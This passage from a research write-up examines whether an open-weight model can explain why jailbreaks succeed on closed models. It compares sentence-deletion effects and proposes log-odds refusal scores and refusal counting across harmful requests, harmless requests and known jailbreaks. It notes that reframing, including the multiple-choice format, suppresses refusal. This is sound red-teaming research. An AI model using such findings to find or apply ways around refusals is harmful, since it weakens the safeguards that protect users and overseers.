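A more serious limit for red-teaming is that Qwen could be used to explain a target's errors only when it made the same ones. In Qwen's top third, the two models' top sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time when both gave the same wrong answer, but 40% to 49% of the time when only the target was wrong, which was no better than on the remaining prompts. Since a jailbreak is a failure of the target, an open-weight model that resists it is probably a poor guide to why it worked on the closed model.

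### From true-or-false questions to red-teaming

None of these tasks involved harmful requests. The experiment closest to a jailbreak replaced the system prompt to change a task's framing. Chlenski and colleagues tried ten alternative system prompts on all eleven models, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Agreement on the answers rose from an average r² of 0.385 to 0.480, but agreement on how each new prompt shifted the answers was only 0.092. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had an r² of only 0.095 on the shifts, compared with 0.840 on the answers.

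That is discouraging for explanations of jailbreaks, since many jailbreaks also work by reframing a request. However, the system prompts were meant to improve accuracy, and in a related test they left about 90% of answers unchanged. A jailbreak that turns a refusal into compliance has a much larger effect, which could be more consistent between models.

Agreement on true-or-false questions may also come from training that has little to do with refusal. In the Qwen models, the log-odds separated questions whose answer was true from those whose answer was false only after instruction tuning. Models also learn to refuse during this later training, but developers have more freedom in deciding what a model should refuse than in deciding whether a passage supports a statement.

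The closed models in the test are also old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and will shut down both in its API on 14 January 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

Few of their successors allow the same test. The study left out the GPT-5 family for lack of log-probabilities, but users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, obtained some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning is off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

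Claude is no easier to test: Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists log-probability requests as "ignored". A reply to J_Kvt on Google's forum confirmed that Gemini 3 models leave out log-probabilities by design.

Even where the option remains, it applies only to a model answering without reasoning, and a model that reasons first could rely on different parts of the prompt.

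### The same test for refusals

A test for refusals needs a number that plays the part of the log-odds. Arditi and colleagues used one that would work. For each model, they listed the tokens that most often begin its refusals and added up the probabilities of those tokens at the start of the reply. With P as this sum, the score is

log(P / (1 − P))

Because 1 − P includes every other token, this score is no longer an exact projection of the hidden state onto one direction. Comparing one refusal token with one compliance token would make the projection exact again, but would miss replies that start with other tokens.

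In some models, the first token of a response is a good indicator of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B begins the large majority of its refusals, and almost none of its compliant answers, with "I". Responses to harmless requests have more varied openings. In a test in *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, the most likely first token on such requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26.

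But a fixed phrase can be a weak measure of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scored prompts by the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would begin its reply with "I can't". The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals, yet the score had an AUROC of only 0.764. So researchers would need to check the score against full replies from every model, including the closed one.

Turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions would give cleaner log-odds but undermine the test, because *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that this format itself suppresses refusal. The two models it studied settled on an answer letter in their middle layers, whether or not they would have refused the same question in open-ended form.

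With a reliable score, the procedure could follow the BoolQ test. Researchers would give both models harmful requests, harmless requests and known jailbreaks, delete one sentence at a time, and compare how much each deletion changed each model's tendency to refuse. They should compare the models separately on prompts that both refuse and prompts that both answer. Otherwise, the difference between harmful and harmless requests would inflate the agreement, as the correct answer did on BoolQ. They should also exclude the sentence that contains the request, since deleting it would stop almost any model from refusing.

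Sentences are a better unit than words when one model stands in for another. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measures how strongly individual words push a model towards refusal, using a direction built from matched pairs of harmful and neutral words. A list of these words could be useful for one model, but the low fidelity for single words on BoolQ suggests that the list may not hold for another. The BoolQ test measured a word's effect in individual prompts, though, and its average effect over many prompts could carry over better.

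Closed models pose a further problem because they return only the most likely tokens, 19 in this study. If a model is almost certain to refuse or comply, the tokens for the other outcome may be missing. On BoolQ, missing tokens excluded about a quarter of the deletions for the typical pair involving GPT-4.1. Clearly harmful requests could lead to more exclusions, and borderline requests would lead to fewer.

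For Claude and other models that don't provide log-probabilities, researchers could send each prompt many times and count refusals. This works when a model refuses some of the time. With 100 replies to each version of a prompt and a refusal rate near 50%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Counting works poorly when the refusal rate is near 0% or 100%. If a deletion lowers the rate from 99.9% to 98%, the log-odds of refusal fall by 3, a large change, but 100 replies to each version would contain about 0 compliant answers before the deletion and 2 after it. The counts would also include refusals from filters as well as from the model.
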